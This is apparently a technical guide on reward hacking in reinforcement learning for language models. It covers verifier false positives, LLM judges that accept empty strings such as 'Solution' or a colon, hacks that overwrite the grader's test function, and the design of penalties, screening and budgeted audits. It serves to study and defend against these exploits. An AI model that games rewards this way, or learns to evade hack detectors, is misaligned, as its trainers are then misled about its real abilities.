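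The simplest test of a reward is to score an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes such an agent passing 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The grader mainly compared the final state of a database with the expected state, and some tasks, such as refusing a refund on a non-refundable ticket, required no change. The same test can also show that a verifier does not have this flaw. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark, a do-nothing agent passed none of the 397 validation tasks.

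Malformed answers test the parser. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated them automatically, including tool calls with duplicate fields and programs that printed the expected output instead of returning it. The test set should also include correct answers, because a validator can get a perfect score on bad answers without evaluating them. An open-source validator accepted none of Ray's 80 bad tool calls, but only because it failed to parse any of them.

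The main danger with judge models is that they can accept generic answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was supposed to compare each response with a reference answer, but it accepted phrases such as "Solution" and "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

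Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten such strings, including a single space, a full stop and a colon, as answers to questions from five datasets. None of the strings answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst case for one string and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
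| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models are now old, and newer judges may do better. But an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human labels on normal responses (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

The researchers fine-tuned their own judge, Master-RM-7B, on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions and labelled as wrong. None of the ten test strings appeared in the added examples, so the judge had learned to reject more than a fixed list of phrases.

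Changing the prompt also helped in some cases. When the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance fell from 87.6 percent to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on a general reasoning dataset. Having the judge reason step by step and vote five times lowered overall average acceptance for the 72-billion-parameter model but raised it from 12.6 to 40.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one. A test of a judge should therefore use exactly the prompt and settings planned for training.

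### Estimating error rates from 200 passes

A verifier's false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong responses it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the fraction of correct responses it rejects. An audit of accepted responses measures the hacked share, which is the fraction of those responses that are wrong, but doesn't directly measure either rate. Converting the hacked share to a false-positive rate requires an estimate of how many wrong responses the verifier rejected.

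Suppose the starting model produces 10,000 responses and the verifier accepts 4,000. Auditors label 200 of the accepted responses, chosen at random, and find 12 wrong. The estimated hacked share p is 12/200, or 6 percent. With n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95 percent Wilson interval, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when p is small, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

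or 3.5 to 10.2 percent. The 4,000 accepted responses therefore include about 240 hacks, with a plausible range of roughly 140 to 410. Auditors also label 200 of the 6,000 rejected responses and find 10 correct, which suggests about 300 correct responses among the rejections.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,760 | 300 | 4,060 |
| Wrong | 240 | 5,700 | 5,940 |

The estimated false-positive rate is 240/5,940, or 4.0 percent, with an interval of about 2.4 to 6.7 percent if the count of 5,700 rejected wrong answers is treated as exact. The false-negative rate is 300/4,060, or 7.4 percent. Even if the auditors had found no wrong answers among the 200 passes they checked, up to about 1.5 percent of passes could plausibly have been hacked.

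The interval is too narrow if many of the 200 passes answer the same prompts, because a verifier that makes a mistake on a prompt will often make another on the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures within groups of eight responses. If the same correlation held here, 200 passes from 25 prompts would be equivalent to only 200/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 42, independent passes, and the interval for the hacked share would widen to about 2 to 17 percent. It is better to draw each pass from a different prompt, choosing prompts in proportion to their number of passes.

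*Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines the two rates in Youden's J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. In the example it is 0.89. If errors are random, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong responses is multiplied by J, so learning slows as J falls and goes in the wrong direction when J is negative. J weights both kinds of error equally, but false positives can do more harm. In a code-generation experiment tabulated by Gupta and Joshi, two verifiers both had a J of 0.3. Training with the verifier that made mostly false-positive errors gave a final score of 14.6, compared with 16.0 for the one that made mostly false-negative errors and 20.8 for an error-free verifier.

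Random errors are also a poor model of a verifier bug. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that training tolerated a moderate amount of noise, but the researchers redrew the errors every time the model returned to a prompt, so no wrong answer could earn reward reliably. A real bug rewards the same wrong answer every time, so an audit should record what the false positives have in common as well as how many there are.

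### Rules and models as maths verifiers

Maths verifiers show how the two kinds of error trade off. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label 8,000 responses to problems from four datasets, after confirming that it agreed with people. On responses from a strong reasoning model, more than 99 percent of the answers that three popular rule-based verifiers accepted were correct. But the verifiers rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, and up to 22 percent on the hardest dataset. Rules can miss, for example, that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes". The verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

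Small configuration choices also affect how many correct answers a verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same correct rewritten answers. The audit also found a rule that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, so rule-based verifiers can also systematically accept wrong answers.

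To recover correct answers that the rules had missed, Huang and colleagues passed every rejected response to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They tested the model both as it was and after fine-tuning it to verify answers. Among these responses, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model accepted from 49 to 62 percent, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68 to 73 percent. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each verifier.

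| Verifier during training | Best average on six maths benchmarks | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | No |
| Rules, then the original small model | 57.3 | No |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned small model | 55.6 | Yes, after about 450 iterations |

The policy learned to exploit the verifier that did better on labelled data, mostly by answering with a single symbol such as "{" or a long run of gibberish. Training eventually collapsed.

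Testing the fine-tuned verifier on deliberately bad answers would have given some warning, since it accepted lone symbols 29.5 percent of the time. But the original model accepted them 23.6 percent of the time, and training with it as the verifier went well, perhaps because the policy never found the weakness. Failing such a test therefore shows that a verifier has a real flaw, but not whether a particular policy will find it.

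xVerify-3B, a model that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, was much harder to fool. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward GPT-4o would have given. They recommend using rules where rules rarely miss correct answers, adding a model elsewhere, and preferring models that give a direct verdict. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly reports that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

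Huang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, because Qwen2.5-72B accepted lone symbols only 0.4 percent of the time in Huang and colleagues' tests. Different prompts probably explain much of the gap. Huang and colleagues seem to have shown the question only to the fine-tuned verifiers, not to Qwen2.5-72B, and leaving out the question made Qwen2.5-72B much harder to fool on maths.

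### Repairing the verifier and testing again

Adding repairs one at a time shows how much each one helps. In Ray's experiments, a maths verifier that accepted the first number anywhere in a response passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, checking for contradictory final answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers more strictly brought it to zero.

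Stricter rules can also reject good answers. On Ray's test set, a strict verifier avoided the ten false positives produced by Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker. However, it could parse only 76 percent of the responses, compared with 90 percent for Math-Verify. Developers should therefore rerun the verifier on the correct answers after every repair.

When a coding reward can be exploited, the usual repair is to add a test that the exploit fails. Rajan found that the official fix also failed 61.9 percent of the repair tests written by a language model, so those tests would have rejected correct work. Running each new test on both the official fix and the exploit catches such errors.

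Sometimes the task description is at fault because it omits a requirement that the tests check. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 software tasks, 1,091 of which had tests that rejected a patch consistent with the description. Repairs usually added the missing requirement to the description. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit and revealed nothing about the solution.

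One round of testing rarely finds every flaw. SWE-Bench Pro V2's maintainers flagged 387 tasks in their second round and 200 in their third. Rajan later made one attempt on each of 100 released tasks to get a wrong patch accepted, and succeeded on 23. Judges need repeated testing too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which fine-tuning judges on known exploit strings prevented every collapse seen before, but a new search found strings that the fine-tuned judges still accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

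The result of an attack also depends on how capable the attacker is. Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong patches that passed on 22.4 percent of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them on 57.8 percent. An audit should therefore use an attacker at least as capable as the policy is likely to become. When time is short, developers should first repair errors that can be exploited on many prompts, because these are the most likely to spread.

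### What an audit predicted on MBPP

Zhang's preregistered comparison of weak and strong MBPP tests also measured how well a low-compute audit predicts what training will reward. Both sets of runs used the same 250 exercises, random seeds and compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the starting model. Zhang defined an exercise's leakiness as the fraction of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones.

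Zhang found that leakiness predicted where false positives would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 exercises flagged as leaky, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173. The 18 worst test suites accounted for about half of the false positives, so repairing those suites could have removed much of the problem.

A clean result was weaker evidence on hard exercises, because few of the 16 programs passed. If four passed and none was a false positive, the true leakiness could still be as high as 60 percent. During training, false positives appeared on 74 exercises that had looked clean in the audit.

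The leakier tests did no measurable overall damage. The stricter tests had a 0.20-point advantage on new problems, with a 90 percent interval from −0.42 to 0.74 points. That interval was well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance, although the experiment could not reliably detect a gap smaller than that margin. The share of false positives also did not grow in 800-step runs on two other models.

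Not every leak is as harmless as this one. The MBPP false positives were mostly separate mistakes, whereas a single trick worked throughout the LeetCode environment. On the MBPP exercise with the largest persistent supply of false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A stronger policy, or one that writes longer programs, may also find exploits that Zhang's small models could not.

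The audit would also miss a hack that the starting model almost never produces. In the Countdown-Code experiments, a sample from the starting checkpoint would have shown no hacking, but listing what the policy could edit would have exposed the problem.

### When the rubric is at fault

With a rubric, a response can earn undeserved reward because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave out something important. In the Scale AI study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the responses with the same rubrics.

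Before training, the researchers compared the verifiers with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts in each field. In 10.3 percent of all medical judgements and 19.8 percent of all science judgements, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the panel had rejected. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8 and 5.5 percent.

The gap widened during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the policy newly satisfied according to its verifier and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. The researchers ran each configuration only once, but larger policies trained with the weak medical verifier showed the same pattern.

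Both verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes. The most common, at about a third of cases, was marking a criterion with two requirements as met when the response satisfied only one. Developers can test for this before training by writing answers that satisfy only one of the two requirements.

A better verifier did not fix the rubric. After medical training with the strong verifier, the model was preferred to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts when the panel of three judges graded with the rubric. When the same judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

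The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent depended on accuracy or on leaving things out. The policy could raise its score by adding material, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and the judges may share biases. Still, developers can check a rubric for this flaw before training by adding relevant but false statements to a good answer and seeing whether its score falls.

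## Setting penalties for false positives and wrong answers

Even a repaired verifier accepts some wrong responses, so developers often also subtract reward for errors. A penalty's size matters only relative to the other rewards in the same group, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and usually divides by the standard deviation. With that division, if a correct answer earns 1 and every other answer earns the same lower score, the advantages are identical whether that score is 0, −1 or −100. A penalty changes what the policy learns when it gives different rewards to outcomes that used to earn the same reward, such as a hack and a correct answer, or a wrong answer and an admission of not knowing.

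### What to pay a caught hack

Li, Wang and colleagues show that when a stronger check finds that an accepted response is a hack, lowering its reward to that of a well-formed failure can be too weak a correction. In the LeetCode environment, where a response can overwrite the grader's test function, the reward for a pass, a, is 3.5 and the reward for a well-formed failure, b, is 0.5. The table shows a group of 16 responses with four hacks and twelve failures, in which the check catches all four hacks.

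| Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no correction) | +1.68 | +2.25 |
| 2.0 (half the gain removed) | +1.68 | +1.13 |
| 0.5 (b) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (2b − a) | −1.68 | −2.25 |

Giving the hack a reward of b instead of a makes all sixteen rewards equal, so the group produces no update and the push towards the hack disappears. A reward of 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it, exactly reverses the push. Li, Wang and colleagues call this the reflected penalty. Removing only half the hack's gain has no effect when the trainer divides by the standard deviation, because the division scales the smaller gap back up.

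Giving hacks a reward of b works better when the group also contains correct answers. In a group with two hacks, two correct answers and twelve failures, this reward gives each hack an advantage of −0.37, while the reflected penalty gives −1.94. A reward of b is therefore weakest on hard problems, where a hack is often the only kind of response that passes.

The researchers compared the two corrections by starting from a checkpoint at which 24 percent of responses were hacks and checking every accepted response for 40 steps. When caught hacks earned b, the hack rate over the last ten steps was 21.1, 1.4 and 8.4 percent on three random seeds. With the reflected penalty, it was zero on all three seeds. The reflected penalty also nearly eliminated responses that overwrote the test function but also solved the problem.

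Giving caught hacks a reward of b worked in *Steering RL Training*, where a penalty of 3 lowered their reward to 0.5. With exact labels, the trained models hacked about 0 percent of the time. But those runs began with the original model, which almost never hacked. A reward of b may be enough to keep a model from learning to hack, but it seems less reliable at removing a hack the model has already learned.

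If all sixteen responses to a prompt are hacks and the check catches them all, no penalty helps, because their rewards are equal again. It is therefore better to introduce the penalty while some responses to each prompt are still honest.

### When the detector makes mistakes

Exact labels are rarely available during training, so developers rely on a detector, which may be a judge model or a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations). Both miss some hacks and flag some honest responses.

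Suppose the detector gets 10 percent of its labels wrong at random, and the trainer subtracts a fixed penalty of 3 from every flagged response. A hack earns 0.5 when it is flagged, which happens nine times in ten, and 3.5 when it is missed, for an average of 0.8. A failure earns 0.5 nine times in ten and −2.5 when it is wrongly flagged, for an average of 0.2.

| Average reward | Penalty 3 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 6 |
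|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 0.8 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| Failure | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Correct answer | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

With a penalty of 3, hacks still earn more than failures, even though the detector catches 90 percent of them. In general, if the detector flags a fraction r of hacks and a fraction f of other responses, a penalty P makes hacks worth less than failures only when

P > (a − b) / (r − f)

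The denominator is Youden's J for the detector. Here it is 0.8, so the penalty has to exceed 3.75.

One of the runs in *Steering RL Training* failed in this way. Its detector used exact labels with 10 percent flipped, and its penalty was 3. Around step 50, a few hacks escaped detection and raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all responses. By about step 100, roughly 20 percent of responses were hacks, and they were earning the predicted average of 0.8. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which would lower a hack's average reward to −0.1, and they compare this with the 0.5 that an unflagged failure earns. But the detector would also wrongly flag some failures, so the average failure would earn 0.1, only 0.2 more than the average hack.

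A policy usually has a better alternative to hacking than certain failure, because an honest attempt sometimes succeeds. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 under this detector when the policy solves 35 percent of problems, which is more than the 0.8 for a hack. The same arithmetic gives a break-even solve rate of

1 − P(r − f) / (a − b)

or 20 percent for a penalty of 3. On problems the policy solves less often than that, hacking still pays better. The original model solved only about 20 percent of the training problems, so hacking would have paid on many of them.

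This calculation also helps explain why realistic detectors did poorly in the ten-seed study by Wong and colleagues. Before training, their probe caught 51 percent of hacks and flagged 9.6 percent of other responses. With a penalty of 3, that puts the break-even solve rate at 59 percent. Their judge, Qwen3-235B, caught 67 percent and flagged 3.5 percent, for a break-even rate of 36 percent. At a solve rate of 35 percent, hacking therefore earned more reward than trying to solve the problem with the probe, and roughly the same with the judge. The model hacked in most runs with either detector. Models can also learn to evade a detector during training, so recall measured beforehand is likely to overstate the share of hacks it will catch.

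An individual run can turn out differently than average rewards would suggest. With 30 percent of labels flipped and a penalty of 3, a hack would earn 1.4 on average, well above an honest attempt. But none of the penalty runs with such labels in *Steering RL Training* ended with more than 20 percent hacking. Hacks were so rare early on that the first few could easily have been caught and suppressed.

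### Penalising or screening

The trainer can leave a flagged response out of the update instead of penalising it. *Steering RL Training* calls this screening and compares it with a penalty of 3, using three runs for each combination.

| Detector | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | No run hacked | 1 of 3 runs hacked |
| Judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Some protection | 2 of 3 runs hacked |

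Across all detectors, including those with deliberately flipped labels, hacking ended above 20 percent in four screening runs and one penalty run.

At equal detector accuracy, the screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more coding problems than the penalised ones, with a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 4.3. A GRPO penalty applies to every token in a response, so penalising a wrongly flagged solution makes its good code less likely, along with whatever triggered the flag. With screening, the same mistake only means that the response goes unused. Under both methods, less accurate detectors reduced the model's coding ability, and the judge reduced it most. With exact labels, however, both methods produced models that were better at coding than those trained without the loophole, a result the researchers could not explain.

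In the larger study, however, Wong and colleagues found that hacking broke out in four of ten seeds even when screening with exact labels removed every hack. Correct solutions that also overwrote the test function did not count as hacks, so they stayed in the update and earned full reward, which taught the policy to keep overwriting it. Screening should therefore cover the suspicious action even when the answer is correct.

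Screening can also fail by removing too many responses. In one run from *Steering RL Training*, a probe began to flag more than half of all responses. The few hacks it missed then made up a large share of the remaining responses, and hacking became dominant within a few steps.

Both very small and very large penalties caused problems. In the larger study, a penalty of half the correctness reward did not reduce hacking, which is unsurprising because a caught hack would still earn 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, four times as much as a failure. When the penalty was twice the correctness reward and scaled to the probe's score, almost every response lost something and 40 percent of runs collapsed. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote trivial code, such as a function that returned its input, because the probe gave such code a low score. Failed responses that avoided the penalty then earned more than those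 that did not, and in many groups this was the only difference left to learn from.

The choice of detector matters as much as the size of the penalty. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B were 85 and 86 percent accurate as judges. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 percent of test problems, compared with 12.7 percent with Qwen3-235B. A probe trained on examples of the actual hack also worked much better than one trained on other kinds of deception.

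Accepting many false positives can be worthwhile if it raises recall. In another of Wong and colleagues' environments, the model gives medical advice, and the hack is to agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Lowering the probe's threshold raised the share of hacks it caught from 18 to 75 percent and the share of other responses it flagged from 10 to 48 percent, so its J increased from 0.08 to 0.27. Combined with easier training questions and screening in place of a penalty, the lower threshold cut the hack rate by 22 points and accuracy by about one point. In a third environment, where the model invents facts to make biographies look detailed, similar changes to the probe reduced hacking by only 9 points, but a stronger judge with a lower threshold reduced it by 86.

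*hacktrace* (2026) reports a more successful penalty, proportional to the score of a detector trained on examples of cheating. Without the penalty, 82 to 91 percent of the passing programs written by Qwen3-8B cheated, and only 5 to 8 percent of attempts passed honestly. In the best setting, 1.5 percent of passes were cheats and 30.8 percent of attempts passed honestly. Only about half of those honest passes also passed a hidden set of tests, so ordinary false positives remained even after the penalty had removed nearly all the cheating.

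### Auditing on a limited budget

A reliable check often exists but takes too many resources to run on every response. Li, Wang and colleagues asked which accepted responses to check when only some can be checked. At each step, their method audits every accepted response in the group with the fewest, then moves to the group with the next fewest, and stops when it has checked a fixed fraction of all accepted responses in the batch. The hacks it catches receive the reflected penalty.

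The method audits groups with few passes first because GRPO reinforces a lone pass most strongly. In a group of 16, one check on a single hack changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. If the group contains twelve hacks, it takes twelve checks to audit them all, and each advantage changes only from +0.56 to −0.56. Hacks are also more common among the passes on hard problems. In the first five training steps on LeetCode, 55 to 63 percent of the method's checks found a hack, compared with 44 to 46 percent when it audited groups in random order.

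The researchers compared audit methods on LeetCode, starting from the same checkpoint as before and using the reflected penalty and an audit budget of 33 percent of passes. The ranges cover three seeds, except for the single run without an audit.

| Responses audited | Hack rate, last 10 of 40 steps | Checks used |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
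| Single passes at random | 46–56% | About twice as many as fewest-first |
| None | 53% | 0 |

The successful method needed fewer checks because the budget was a fraction of passes, and there were fewer passes once the hacks had gone. On new problems, its models hacked at most 0.3 percent of the time, while those from random group audits hacked 49 to 62 percent. Accuracy was about the same. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game with an editable checker, auditing groups in random order also failed, though the researchers ran that comparison only once.

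Both the audit order and the reflected penalty were necessary. When the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes but set the reward for caught hacks to b, the final hack rate was 46 percent, about the same as when they audited eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, it was 0.04 percent. Under the weaker correction, hacking spread to groups in which most responses passed, which the audits no longer covered.

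Auditing 20 percent of passes suppressed hacking on both seeds tested, but auditing 10 percent left it at 40 and 45 percent. At the lower audit rate, raising the penalty so that caught hacks earned −11.5 reduced hacking for only about 15 steps before it returned. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps any advantage in a group of 16 from going below −3.75, so making the penalty harsher eventually has no further effect. Multiplying the corrections after the division did work in a single run.

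Statisticians usually handle partial checking by giving each finding extra weight, so that the average correction equals that of a full audit. In Countdown-Code, a pass earns a reward of 1.2, the reflected penalty is −0.8, and the trainer can audit 28 percent of passes. If it picks individual passes at random, it has to give each caught hack a reward of 1.2 − 2/0.28 ≈ −5.94 so that the average reward for a hack is 0.72 × 1.2 + 0.28 × (−5.94) ≈ −0.8.

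This unbiased correction suppressed hacking, but its models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than those from the fewest-passes-first method. A version that weighted whole groups solved 8 to 11.5 points fewer. The loss seems to come from noise, since a few very large corrections replace many moderate ones. Their average target doesn't explain it, because a full audit with the reflected penalty came within about two points of fewest-passes-first on every seed. Directing more of the weighted audits to groups with few passes recovered most of the loss in one run.

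The researchers had to turn off division by the standard deviation for the single-pass version, because the hack rate stayed at 19 percent with it on. In a group of four hacks and four failures where the audit catches one hack, that hack gets an advantage of −2.42, but its very low reward pulls the mean down so far that the three missed hacks get +0.59 and the failures +0.17. Averaged over the number of hacks the audit might catch, the push on hacks in such a group is close to zero, whereas a full audit would push strongly against them.

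These experiments used small models and lasted only 40 steps, and the researchers assumed that the strong verifier was reliable. If it misses certain kinds of error, even a well-designed audit will steer the policy towards them.

### False alarms in detection tasks

In a detection task, such as finding vulnerabilities in code, the policy itself decides when to raise an alarm. Suppose a true alarm earns 1, a false alarm costs λ, and silence earns nothing. If the policy thinks there is a probability p of a real vulnerability, an alarm earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it pays when

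p > λ / (1 + λ)

The next table applies this rule to a dataset in which 20 percent of cases are real.

| Cost of a false alarm (λ) | An alarm pays above | Average reward for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | +0.12 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | −3.0 |

If λ is below 0.25, a policy can gain reward by flagging every case without learning anything. If λ is large, training can suppress alarms in general. For example, if an untrained model's alarms are right 40 percent of the time and λ is 4, each alarm loses 2 points on average. Once no response in a group raises an alarm, the group no longer produces an update, so the model may never learn to tell real cases from clean ones.

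With standard GRPO, however, λ may have no effect. All the responses in a group concern the same case, so if each gives a single yes-or-no verdict, the alarms in the group are either all true or all false. For a clean case, the rewards are 0 and −λ, and dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation cancels λ. The policy then learns as if λ were 1. A designer who wants another threshold has to drop the division or multiply the advantages on clean cases by λ afterwards.

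Published vulnerability detectors often use symmetric rewards. *From SFT to RL* (2026) uses a basic reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. *VULPO* (2025) likewise assigns −1 both for missing a vulnerability and for reporting one that a patch has already fixed. With symmetric rewards, reporting a vulnerability has the higher expected reward when the probability that the code is vulnerable exceeds 50 percent. A model that always answers "safe" still averages 0.6 under the ±1 rule if only 20 percent of the code is vulnerable, but it averages zero if the data contains equal numbers of vulnerable and patched versions. Both papers also reward the model's analysis of the vulnerability, which is harder to guess than a yes or no.

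*Peer Pressure* (2026) analyses a reward for a model that states the probability that code is vulnerable. The reward gives a score that is highest on average when the model reports its real belief, and subtracts a fixed penalty if the model reports 50 percent or more for clean code. A moderate penalty discourages only weak alarms. With balanced classes and a penalty of 0.1, a fifth of the maximum score, the model's best report is just under 50 percent whenever its real belief is between 50 and about 73 percent. Above that range, its best report is still its real belief.

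When the output is a list, a policy can find every true item by listing every candidate. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) trains models to extract signs of an attack, such as the web addresses a malicious script contacts. A list that contains only false items gets a negative precision score, with a larger deduction if the script contained no such signs. If the list mixes true and false items, the reward divides recall by 1 + 0.65E, where E is the number of false items. For a response that finds every true item, two false items reduce the recall credit from 1 to 0.43, and ten reduce it to 0.13.

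A model can also learn to give empty answers without an explicit penalty. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su and colleagues, 2026), a model marks unsupported passages in a text and is rewarded with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On a clean text, marking nothing always earns the full score. On a text with errors, even a good attempt usually earns less and can fall below the group's mean. GRPO therefore pushed the policy towards marking nothing. The researchers countered this by multiplying the advantages on clean texts by a factor below one.

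*SOPO* (2026) reports results that fit this pattern for ordinary GRPO on the same task. Of the passages its four-billion-parameter baseline marked, 66 percent were real errors, but it found only 55 percent of the errors. The gap was wider on summaries, with 71 percent precision and 43 percent recall. Judged by precision alone, the model would have looked better as it marked fewer passages, so developers should track recall as well.

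The threshold also depends on how common real cases are. Suppose a warning sign is four times as likely in vulnerable code as in safe code. In a balanced training set, code with that sign has an 80 percent chance of being vulnerable, so a policy trained with λ = 1 will flag it. If only 2 percent of code is vulnerable in use, the chance falls to about 7.5 percent, and most of the policy's flags will be false. Developers who balance their training data therefore need to raise λ or adjust the model's threshold after training.

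### Wrong answers and abstention

If a question-answering model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the reward favours guessing over abstaining, because a guess might be right. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule from Kalai and colleagues that changes this incentive. A correct answer receives 1, abstaining receives 0, and a wrong answer receives −t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent.

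Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested the version with a threshold of 50 percent. They trained models with GRPO using one of two rewards. The first gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, while the second was a two-way reward that counted abstentions as wrong. Another baseline, R-Tuning, used supervised fine-tuning, with the target changed to "I don't know" for any training question where none of 256 sampled answers was correct. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B, without access to documents, on four sets of factual questions.

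| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention and produced more wrong answers than prompting alone. The three-way reward reduced wrong answers by 57.7 percentage points relative to the two-way reward, but it also reduced correct answers by 10 points. This was worthwhile under the rule, because correct answers made up only about 15 percent of the net reduction in answers. With Llama-3.1-8B and retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 47.7 to 18.8 percent and correct ones from 52.2 to 44.4.

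R-Tuning abstains too often. Its wrong-answer rate was 1.6 percentage points lower than that of the three-way reward, but its correct-answer rate was 8.8 points lower, so about 85 percent of the additional answers it withheld would have been correct. Judged by wrong answers alone, it would have looked like an improvement. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, it answered only 1.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 7.9 percent for prompting alone.

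Reinforcement learning can also make a policy abstain too often, because the advantage of abstaining depends on the policy's current accuracy rather than the accuracy it could reach. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever its group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. If a group of eight has two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the mean reward is −0.25, so the abstentions score above the mean and are reinforced. A policy that solves 30 percent of one type of problem may therefore learn to decline them all, even if more training would have raised its success rate to 80 percent. Once every response in a group abstains, the rewards are all equal and the group provides no signal to attempt an answer. Starting with a small penalty for wrong answers and increasing it once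 accuracy has levelled off might prevent this.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the chosen threshold less exact. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages are the same for a penalty of 1 as for a penalty of 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain all three outcomes.

The verifier also needs a rule for what counts as abstaining. If "I'm not sure, but probably 1912" scores 1 when 1912 is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the policy can avoid the penalty for wrong guesses by adding a disclaimer to every answer. Any response that commits to an answer should therefore receive the full penalty if that answer is wrong.

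## Rewarding format, length and intermediate steps without paying for appearances

Developers often reward qualities beyond a correct answer, such as a readable format, a short response or sound intermediate steps. A policy can usually earn these rewards more easily than it can solve the task, so developers have to design them to stop the policy from pursuing them instead.

### Why format rewards exist

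A verifier can only credit an answer it can find. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma recommends asking for the final answer in a marked box and rejecting any response that doesn't contain exactly one. A looser parser that takes the last number in the text will find a number in almost every response, but that number may be an intermediate result.

In one of Verma's evaluations, the trained model looked broken because it used up its 512-token limit before it gave its boxed answer, and the parser took a number from the working instead. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, strict extraction and thinking mode turned off, it scored 90.5 percent. The base model scored 89.5 percent, a difference well within the noise on 200 questions.

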